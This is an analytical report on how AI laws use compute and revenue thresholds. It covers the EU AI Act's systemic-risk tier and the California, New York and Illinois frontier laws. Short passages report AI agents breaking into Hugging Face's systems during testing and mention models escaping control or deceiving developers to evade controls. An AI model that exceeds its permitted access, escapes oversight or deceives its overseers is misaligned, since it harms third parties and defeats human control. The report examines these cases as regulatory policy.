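Drafters know that risk varies greatly among models above a threshold. They probably still set so few thresholds mainly because a duty to act in proportion to the risk achieves much of what tiers would, without the statute having to list the differences between models. In Kaplow's terms, the law can still be detailed, but the detail is added later.

At first, though, most of that detail will have to come from developers. Courts usually make standards more precise by deciding cases, but where there are few developers and few disputes, "proportionate" could stay vague for years. With an explicit tier, everyone would at least know what the legislature meant.

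Rules and standards can be combined in other ways. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that makes training compute one of several criteria for identifying "critical AI". If officials weighed those criteria together, the law would also use a standard to decide which AI counts as critical. The UK's nuclear regulator uses two thresholds based on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator therefore applies a rule at each end and a standard in the middle, where most of the hard cases are.

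That is an attractive design for AI, but it needs believable risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds also give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

The balance between rules and standards could also change with time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a required testing protocol. Specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would work best. The paper recommends starting with principles, having regulators closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. Requirements should then probably become more specific over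 time.

The recommendation explicitly assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that the risks are changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions seem reasonable for the early years of frontier AI. The advice's weakness is that its three parts only work together. Passing a law full of principles is much easier than hiring the people to supervise it, and a legislature that only passed the law would leave developers to decide what the principles meant.

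### Notches and smooth duties

The notch at a compute threshold, where duties suddenly jump, is one case of a general problem that the legal scholar Adam Kolber discussed in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), Kolber compares a smooth law to a dimmer switch, which changes the light gradually as someone turns the knob, and a bumpy law to an ordinary switch. He dislikes bumpy criminal laws because culpability is a matter of degree, so a person who barely crosses the line into crime should receive a sentence that reflects this. The same complaint applies to a model that barely crosses 10^26 operations.

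*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2020) points out that smoothing also limits the damage from a badly placed line. If crossing the threshold triggers 1,000 hours of testing, each model on the wrong side gets up to 1,000 hours too much or too little. If it triggers 50 hours, the error is 20 times smaller. A legislature that is guessing at the number therefore has good reason to keep the first step small. Kolber also complains that scholars argue about which side of a line some conduct falls on without making clear what should follow from the answer. Debates over 10^25 and 10^26 often have this fault, leaving out the duties attached to each number.

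In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg observes that the law is full of sudden jumps, and sees practical and doctrinal obstacles to removing them. One obstacle is that people disagree about how to classify the things that the law measures. Similarly, people disagree about what counts as training compute for AI.

*Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for using formulas instead of brackets in general. It says that a few brackets are easier to understand and administer, while more brackets reduce the differences between cases inside each one. It claims that virtually all regulations use fewer than ten. A commenter replied that a formula works only where the underlying reality is continuous, because the police can't revoke 90% of someone's driving licence.

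Each seems right about different duties. A regulator could scale the hours of testing, the frequency of audits or the size of a fine, but not a licence or the publication of a safety framework. So a law could use a formula for the duties that can be scaled and keep a fixed threshold for the rest.

Income tax shows another way to avoid a notch. In most systems, moving into a higher bracket raises the tax rate only on the income above the line, so nobody loses money by earning one more dollar. Economists call this a kink. An AI law could similarly require 100 hours of testing for each 10^25 operations above 10^26. A developer at 1.02 × 10^26 would then have to do 20 hours of testing, and the regulator could still ignore every model below the threshold. But a dangerous model just above the threshold would get almost no testing.

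The effect of a notch also depends on its size relative to the cost of the training run. On Heim and Koessler's trend, 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million in 2026, so a duty costing $600,000 would add less than 2%. That might persuade a developer to trim a run that would barely cross the threshold, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to halve a run, whereas a duty costing $20 million might.

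### When another tier is worth having

A small example with invented figures shows how these costs trade off. In it, 16 of the models are above 10^26, close to the number forecast for 2026.

Suppose developers release 36 models in one year that a legislature might cover. Twenty are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and need 50 hours of outside testing each. Twelve are trained with somewhat more than 10^26 and need 400 hours each. The four largest need 1,000 hours each. An unneeded hour of testing wastes $1,000, and skipping a needed hour causes $3,000 of expected harm. Each threshold costs the regulator $1 million a year in guidance, updates and disputes, and supervising each covered model costs $200,000.

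A single line at 10^26 requires 600 hours of testing for each of the 16 models it covers. Two tiers require 400 hours above 10^26 and 1,000 hours above a second, higher line. Three tiers add a line low enough to cover the small models and require 50 hours of testing for them. A sliding duty sets the hours by a formula, which is generously assumed to give every model exactly the testing it needs. The formula costs $1 million a year to maintain, the same as a threshold, and supervision costs $300,000 per model because the regulator has to verify an exact count for all 36.

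| Design | Unneeded hours | Missing hours | Cost of bad fit | Administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2,400 | 2,600 | $10.2 million | $4.2 million | $14.4 million |
| Two tiers | 0 | 1,000 | $3.0 million | $5.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Three tiers | 0 | 0 | $0 | $10.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Sliding duty | 0 | 0 | $0 | $11.8 million | $11.8 million |

The single line over-regulates the middle group by 200 hours per model, under-regulates the largest by 400, and misses the small models altogether. Changing the 600-hour figure doesn't help, because anything from 400 to 1,000 gives the same total error. Each hour that reduces the error for one group adds an hour of error for the other.

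A second tier removes $7.2 million of bad fit for $1 million. A third removes another $3 million but costs $5 million, because the regulator has to supervise 20 more models that need little testing. An extra tier is worth adding when it improves fit by more than the cost of maintaining the line and supervising any models it adds. The sliding duty fits perfectly but has a higher total cost than two tiers. Its total cost would be lower if checking a model's exact count cost less than $200,000, which could happen if cloud companies produced reliable records automatically.

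The result depends on how heavy the duties are. If every duty took a tenth as many hours, the second tier would save only $720,000, less than its $1 million cost. One line can be enough for a law that requires a few documents, but probably not for one that requires months of testing or a licence. Bommasani and colleagues say that thresholds for disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting should follow from the policy's goals. Lawmakers could do that by giving each duty its own threshold, with a low one for cheap reports and a higher one for expensive assessments.

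The result also depends on how bad it is to miss a risk. If a missing hour cost $30,000 instead of $3,000, covering the small models would save $30 million, and the third tier would be worth its $5 million cost. Some people disagree about the number of lines because they disagree about this figure. Someone who thinks a smaller model could contribute to a catastrophe will want a low threshold with light duties, while someone who mainly expects wasted paperwork will not.

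Finally, the example assumes that the second line picks out the right models. If it used a measure unrelated to risk and put four of the 16 covered models in the top tier at random, on average only one of them would be among the four that need 1,000 hours. The cost of bad fit among the covered models would be $7.2 million, the same as under the single line, and the regulator would pay $1 million more. The second tier becomes worth its cost when two of the four are placed in it. In California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, the second line depends on the developer's finances or size, so its value depends on how often the biggest companies also have the most dangerous models.

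## The EU's line for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act also has a second test, but it depends on the model instead of the developer's finances. A provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market, can avoid the stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations if it convinces the European Commission that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. None of the main parties to the 2023 negotiations started with this design.

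### How two tiers emerged in 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and set no duties specific to general-purpose models. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed on a position that would have let the Commission later extend some requirements for high-risk uses to general-purpose AI.

The European Parliament went further in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Article 28b of that position would have imposed duties on every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's size. Providers would have had to register the model in an EU database, involve independent experts in evaluating it, and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted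 material in their training data.

Spain, which negotiated for the member states in the second half of 2023, proposed several tiers in October. According to press reports of the leaked text, transparency duties would have applied to all foundation models, and "very capable" ones would also have needed outside testing. A further group would have included general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

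France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules on foundation models. In a joint paper that Reuters reported in November, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's capabilities and limits, and would at first face no sanctions for breaking the code.

The three governments argued in writing that the risks lie in applications of AI rather than in the technology itself, and they opposed untested rules that could hold back innovation. Many observers said France and Germany also wanted to protect Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, their leading model developers. This inference is plausible, since Mistral's chief executive had publicly argued for regulating applications instead of models, and President Macron complained after the final deal that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

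Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after three days of talks. Providers of all general-purpose models would have light duties, and only providers of the most capable models would also have to manage risk. Parliament kept binding rules on models but accepted that the heavier ones would apply to far fewer of them. The three governments got their codes of practice, which providers could use to show that they complied with the law but not as a substitute for it.

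There is less public evidence about why negotiators chose 10^25. The Commission explained that month that the threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This suggests that negotiators chose the figure with those models in mind. The lack of any European model known to exceed it may also have made the figure easier to agree on, but this is a guess.

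### How a model reaches the upper tier

A provider of any general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 53 also requires the provider to give companies that build on the model the information they need. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these obligations.

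A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this means the most advanced models "at that point in time", so the standard rises as models improve. Testing for these capabilities directly would take benchmarks and other technical tools. As a shortcut, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

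According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Since a developer can estimate the total in advance, the two weeks may well begin before training does. If the provider fails to notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, the Commission can make the designation itself.

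When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations inefficiently might submit benchmark results showing that its model scores far below the leading ones. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, it rejects the argument and the model stays in the upper tier. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

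The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include parameters, data and compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13*), as well as benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Spain's proposal used the same figure for business users, so the tier for widely used systems seems to have been kept as a ground for designation. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider six months after designation, and again six months after a refusal.

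Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect their models against theft and misuse, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, and a code of practice provides much of the detail.

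### Between a rule and a standard

A conclusive threshold would be a pure rule, and a law that covered only "the most advanced models" would be a standard. Under a rebuttable presumption, the threshold determines whether a model is covered unless the provider is willing to pay to contest the result.

Suppose 40 models exceed the threshold, and a full assessment of whether a model poses systemic risk costs $500,000. A standard would require assessing all 40, costing $20 million. Under the presumption, only contested cases need a full assessment, so if four providers contest it, the total is $2 million. Those four cases should mostly involve models for which the threshold is a poor indicator of systemic risk, because providers know their own models and would not usually pay for a challenge they expected to lose.

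The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the provider rather than the Commission. When the evidence is unclear, as it often is for a new model, the provider has to make the case for leaving the model out. The presumption comes close to a plain rule if the Commission rarely accepts providers' arguments, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected this. A successful argument would also have a commercial downside, since the provider would probably have to show that its model was well behind the best ones.

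Designation is meant to correct the opposite error, a dangerous model below 10^25. The Commission has to start the process and find the evidence itself, since the model's provider had no duty to notify it. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document put off work on the designation criteria in 2026. The regime is therefore better at correcting false alarms than misses, although misses are the more worrying failure of a compute threshold.

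### The 2025 guidelines and modified models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is a vague standard. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission added an indicative threshold. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, because it isn't general. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a smaller or more efficient variant counts if the larger model it came from met the test.

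Companies often fine-tune each other's models, so the guidelines also set out when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A third of that is roughly 1.3 × 10^25. If the bank adjusts all 405 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of its own documents, it uses:

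6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about 0.3% of the compute used to train the original model, so the bank does not become a provider. To become one, it would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. It would then have to notify the Commission as the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the original model's training compute is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

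If the bank instead starts from a small model that took 3 × 10^23 operations to train, the same 1.2 × 10^23 operations are 40% of the original total. The bank then becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, but its documentation duties cover only its modification. A company that can't find out or estimate the original total compares its own operations with a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and with a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

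The one-third test exempts nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet it at first. But the share of compute is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Someone could use a tiny fraction of a model's original compute to fine-tune it to stop refusing requests about weapons. That person would not count as a provider under the test, so the Commission would have to deal with the case some other way.

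### Changing the number

Legislators expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts by itself, and it takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within a set period, so the threshold can change without a new law.

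Article 51(3) is less clear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. But the leading models of 2026 use far more than 10^25 operations, so a threshold meant to pick out the state of the art ought to rise. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports raising it, because that definition is tied to the most advanced models.

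France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). They were by then open about their concern for domestic developers, which observers had to infer in 2023. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In October, its research arm published six studies on topics including compute thresholds and a model's reach (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

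In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July, did not change the figure. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review" and appears not to have set a new figure by late 2026.

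On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, 77 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026 and 24 would exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure in the US laws, would therefore remove 53 models, about two-thirds, from the upper tier. They would be subject only to the basic duties unless the Commission designated them one by one. If the threshold stays at 10^25 as newer models advance, more providers can truthfully say that their models are no longer among the most advanced, so rebuttals that legislators thought of as exceptional could become routine.

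### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if those are not enough.

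The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

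One set of requests concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model after release. The other set concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Mätzler reports that providers in the upper tier, those with systemic-risk models, received extra questions on Article 55.

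Reports differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv counted more than 30 for the copyright requests alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about 10 companies received safety requests and about 20 received copyright requests, with OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms among the recipients. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gives a total of just over 30 requests, which fits her figures better.

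Much less is public about the models themselves. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, but no official list appears to be available. There is also no public record of a designation below 10^25 or of a provider contesting the presumption. Providers may have contested it privately, since the Commission had been receiving information from them for a year before its powers began. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Only providers in the upper tier have to report serious incidents, so OpenAI evidently accepts that at least one of its models is in that tier.

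That break-in happened during testing, which raised the question of when the upper tier's duties begin. Google and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found legal experts doubtful about how far the Commission's powers reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

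The notification duty gives the Commission's position some support, because it can apply before a model is finished. But it only requires providers to tell the regulator about a model, not to contain it, and the lawmakers' reading of the exclusion is more natural. If that reading is right, the EU learns about the most powerful models early but cannot enforce most of the upper tier's requirements until those models are released.

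Staffing limits what the Commission can do in either case. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 of the AI Office's roughly 125 staff when enforcement began. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to designation, has 60 experts but had only recently held its first meeting (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Getting access to models can also be difficult. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the same could happen again.

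## The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the EU's law, California's provides no way to contest the threshold and no power to designate smaller models, so its threshold has to classify models correctly more often. Doubts about whether a threshold could do this contributed to the failure of the state's first attempt at such a law.

### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated both operation counts by regulation from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost test, apart from adjustments for inflation. The California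 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, cited the fixed cost test as proof that the bill would not burden start-ups.

The cost test could have exempted more models than it appears to. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price had halved by 2026, as their trend implies, that figure would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26. They call their price optimistic, so the real gap above 10^26 was probably smaller, but it would have grown every year as the price fell.

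The duties were heavy, as the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of a database of AI laws, makes clear. Before training began, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut it down completely
- adopt a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered,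 the penalty would be up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill for regulating models by their cost and size instead of their risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

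The first objection is sound, and compute thresholds do not adequately address it. The second is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because someone can get help making a pathogen from a general chatbot, and no rule about hospitals or hiring offices would apply.

But Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to regulating by size can't fully explain the veto. SB 53's duties were much lighter, and a poor proxy for risk does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers audits and a ban on release.

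### The expert group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025. The group held that a threshold should follow from a policy's goals. Legislators could therefore base a threshold on company size if they wanted to protect start-ups, or on test results for a dangerous capability if they wanted to prevent its misuse. The group thought compute should not be used alone and worked best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

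It also warned against ordinary measures of company size. Small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown, and even OpenAI and Anthropic have few employees by some standards. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

SB 53 follows part of this advice. It uses compute as the filter, which excludes huge companies that are only experimenting, but its second threshold is revenue rather than capability. The law also took its three criteria for reviewing the definitions (early, simple and verifiable coverage) almost unchanged from the group's report.

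### How SB 53 got its second tier

The version of SB 53 before the Assembly in July 2025 covered a single group of developers, those that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that month, proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It also proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

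By September, legislators had amended the bill again to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025). They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also gave developers below the threshold a shorter set of duties.

This last change moved a developer with $300 million in revenue from the full duties to the light ones, and gave some duties to a developer with $50 million, which the July amendments would have left out. So the second tier came out of a compromise over burden, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that legislators had found a difference in risk at $500 million.

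### What each tier owes in California

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do so. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A start-up does not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model, because the developer must itself meet the threshold.

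Every frontier developer has four main duties:

- It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
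- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.
- It must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations.

None of this requires a developer to test anything. A company with $400 million in revenue could meet the publication duty for a very capable model by posting a single web page.

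A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. In the framework, the company must explain how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

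In California, a large frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results in its transparency reports. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months, and run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff.

The revenue test uses the previous year's figure, so a company's tier can lag behind its growth. A developer with $400 million in revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028, regardless of its models' capabilities. Because affiliates' revenue also counts, a small laboratory controlled by a large company is in the upper tier from the start.

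Two good summaries of SB 53 get its tiers slightly wrong. Only large frontier developers have to include risk assessments in their transparency reports, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says every frontier developer must. The law also requires all frontier developers to report incidents, which *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes as a duty of large developers.

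The second mistake is easy to make because the penalty clause covers only the upper tier, large frontier developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from them per violation, depending on its severity, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that published nothing would be breaking the law but wouldn't face a fine under that clause.

### Catastrophic risk and critical incidents

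SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by both its scale and its cause. It must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
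- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources.

The condition about human oversight narrows the second item considerably. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to plan a cyberattack, directs it at every step and causes $2 billion in damage. The harm is large enough, but the second item does not apply because people were supervising the model. The July draft would have covered this attack, since it included models that "assist in a cyberattack".

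The bar for critical safety incidents is similarly high. Theft of a model's files or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other two grounds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under California's law, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 would be reportable only if it hurt someone, caused more than $1 billion in damage, or involved the agents deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would probably have covered it, because that bill treated a model acting on its own as reportable if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

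### Updating the definitions

SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the law's scope by regulation.

This protects companies from an official who might suddenly lower the threshold, but it also makes the threshold slower to change than the EU's, which the Commission can amend without new primary legislation. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. Newsom made a similar point in his veto.

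### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and it barred them from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would give for a model costing $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum traces both RAISE and SB 53 to SB 1047. RAISE as passed resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did.

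Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, date the amendment's signing to 27 March 2026 and its entry into force to 1 January 2027. For the three months between the two signings, the statute contained a cost test that nobody expected to apply, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned in January. Descriptions of RAISE from 2025 are often accurate only for the unamended version, which will never take effect.

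The amended text, in the New York State Senate's copy, has the same two tiers as California's law, with the same numbers and almost the same wording. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and the contents of its transparency reports also match California's. It no longer bans deploying unreasonably risky models.

Several differences remain. A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, identifying themselves and their main owners, and renew it at least every two years. They also share the cost of running the office. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement identifies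 the company but does not cover whether its model is safe.

New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Its penalties, which again apply only to large developers, rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### Illinois brings back the audit

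Illinois modeled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, and its most important addition is independent audits from 2028. California had planned audits twice, from 2026 in SB 1047 and from 2030 in a draft of SB 53, but dropped them both times.

Audits address a weakness in the other laws. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but officials must first learn of the violation, and most of the evidence is inside the company. An auditor with access to internal records is much more likely to notice it. But California's concern about the supply of auditors still applies, and Illinois has given the auditing industry two years less to grow than California's draft did.

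| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Developers above 10^26 operations | Same | Probably the same |
| Upper tier | Those that also have revenue above $500 million | Same | Probably the same |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Not confirmed |
| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed at least every two years | Not confirmed |
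| Independent audits | None | None | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Not confirmed |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enacted in mid-2026 |

### Why the states converged

New York's law moved toward California's mainly because its governor insisted. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments that aligned the act with SB 53. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. The changes fit that account, since New York adopted California's test for who owes the full duties and cut its penalties to much nearer California's level, though those for repeat violations are still higher. New York also kept its own shorter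 reporting deadline, which puts little burden on companies.

Copying was also practical because both states' laws would cover the same few companies, and one framework can satisfy two laws that require the same contents. Different thresholds would have made each company work out its status twice. Similar state laws may also be easier to defend while Congress considers overriding them.

The agreement on $500 million is weak evidence that the number is right, because the states did not choose it independently. California raised a lower figure to $500 million to satisfy opponents, and New York then adopted that figure. The later laws add different duties, which are registration and faster reporting in New York and audits in Illinois. These duties will probably apply to the same group of developers, which should make their effects easier to compare.

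### The first year of SB 53

When SB 53 passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 24 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2026, but there is no official count to check this against.

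California has no register of covered developers, so each company decides for itself whether the law applies. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. The state's expert group had warned about this, citing an earlier AI law in New York under which companies judged their own coverage and many reported nothing. New York's new registration duty should help, but only for large developers. Companies in the lower tier are less well known and will remain hard to count in both states.

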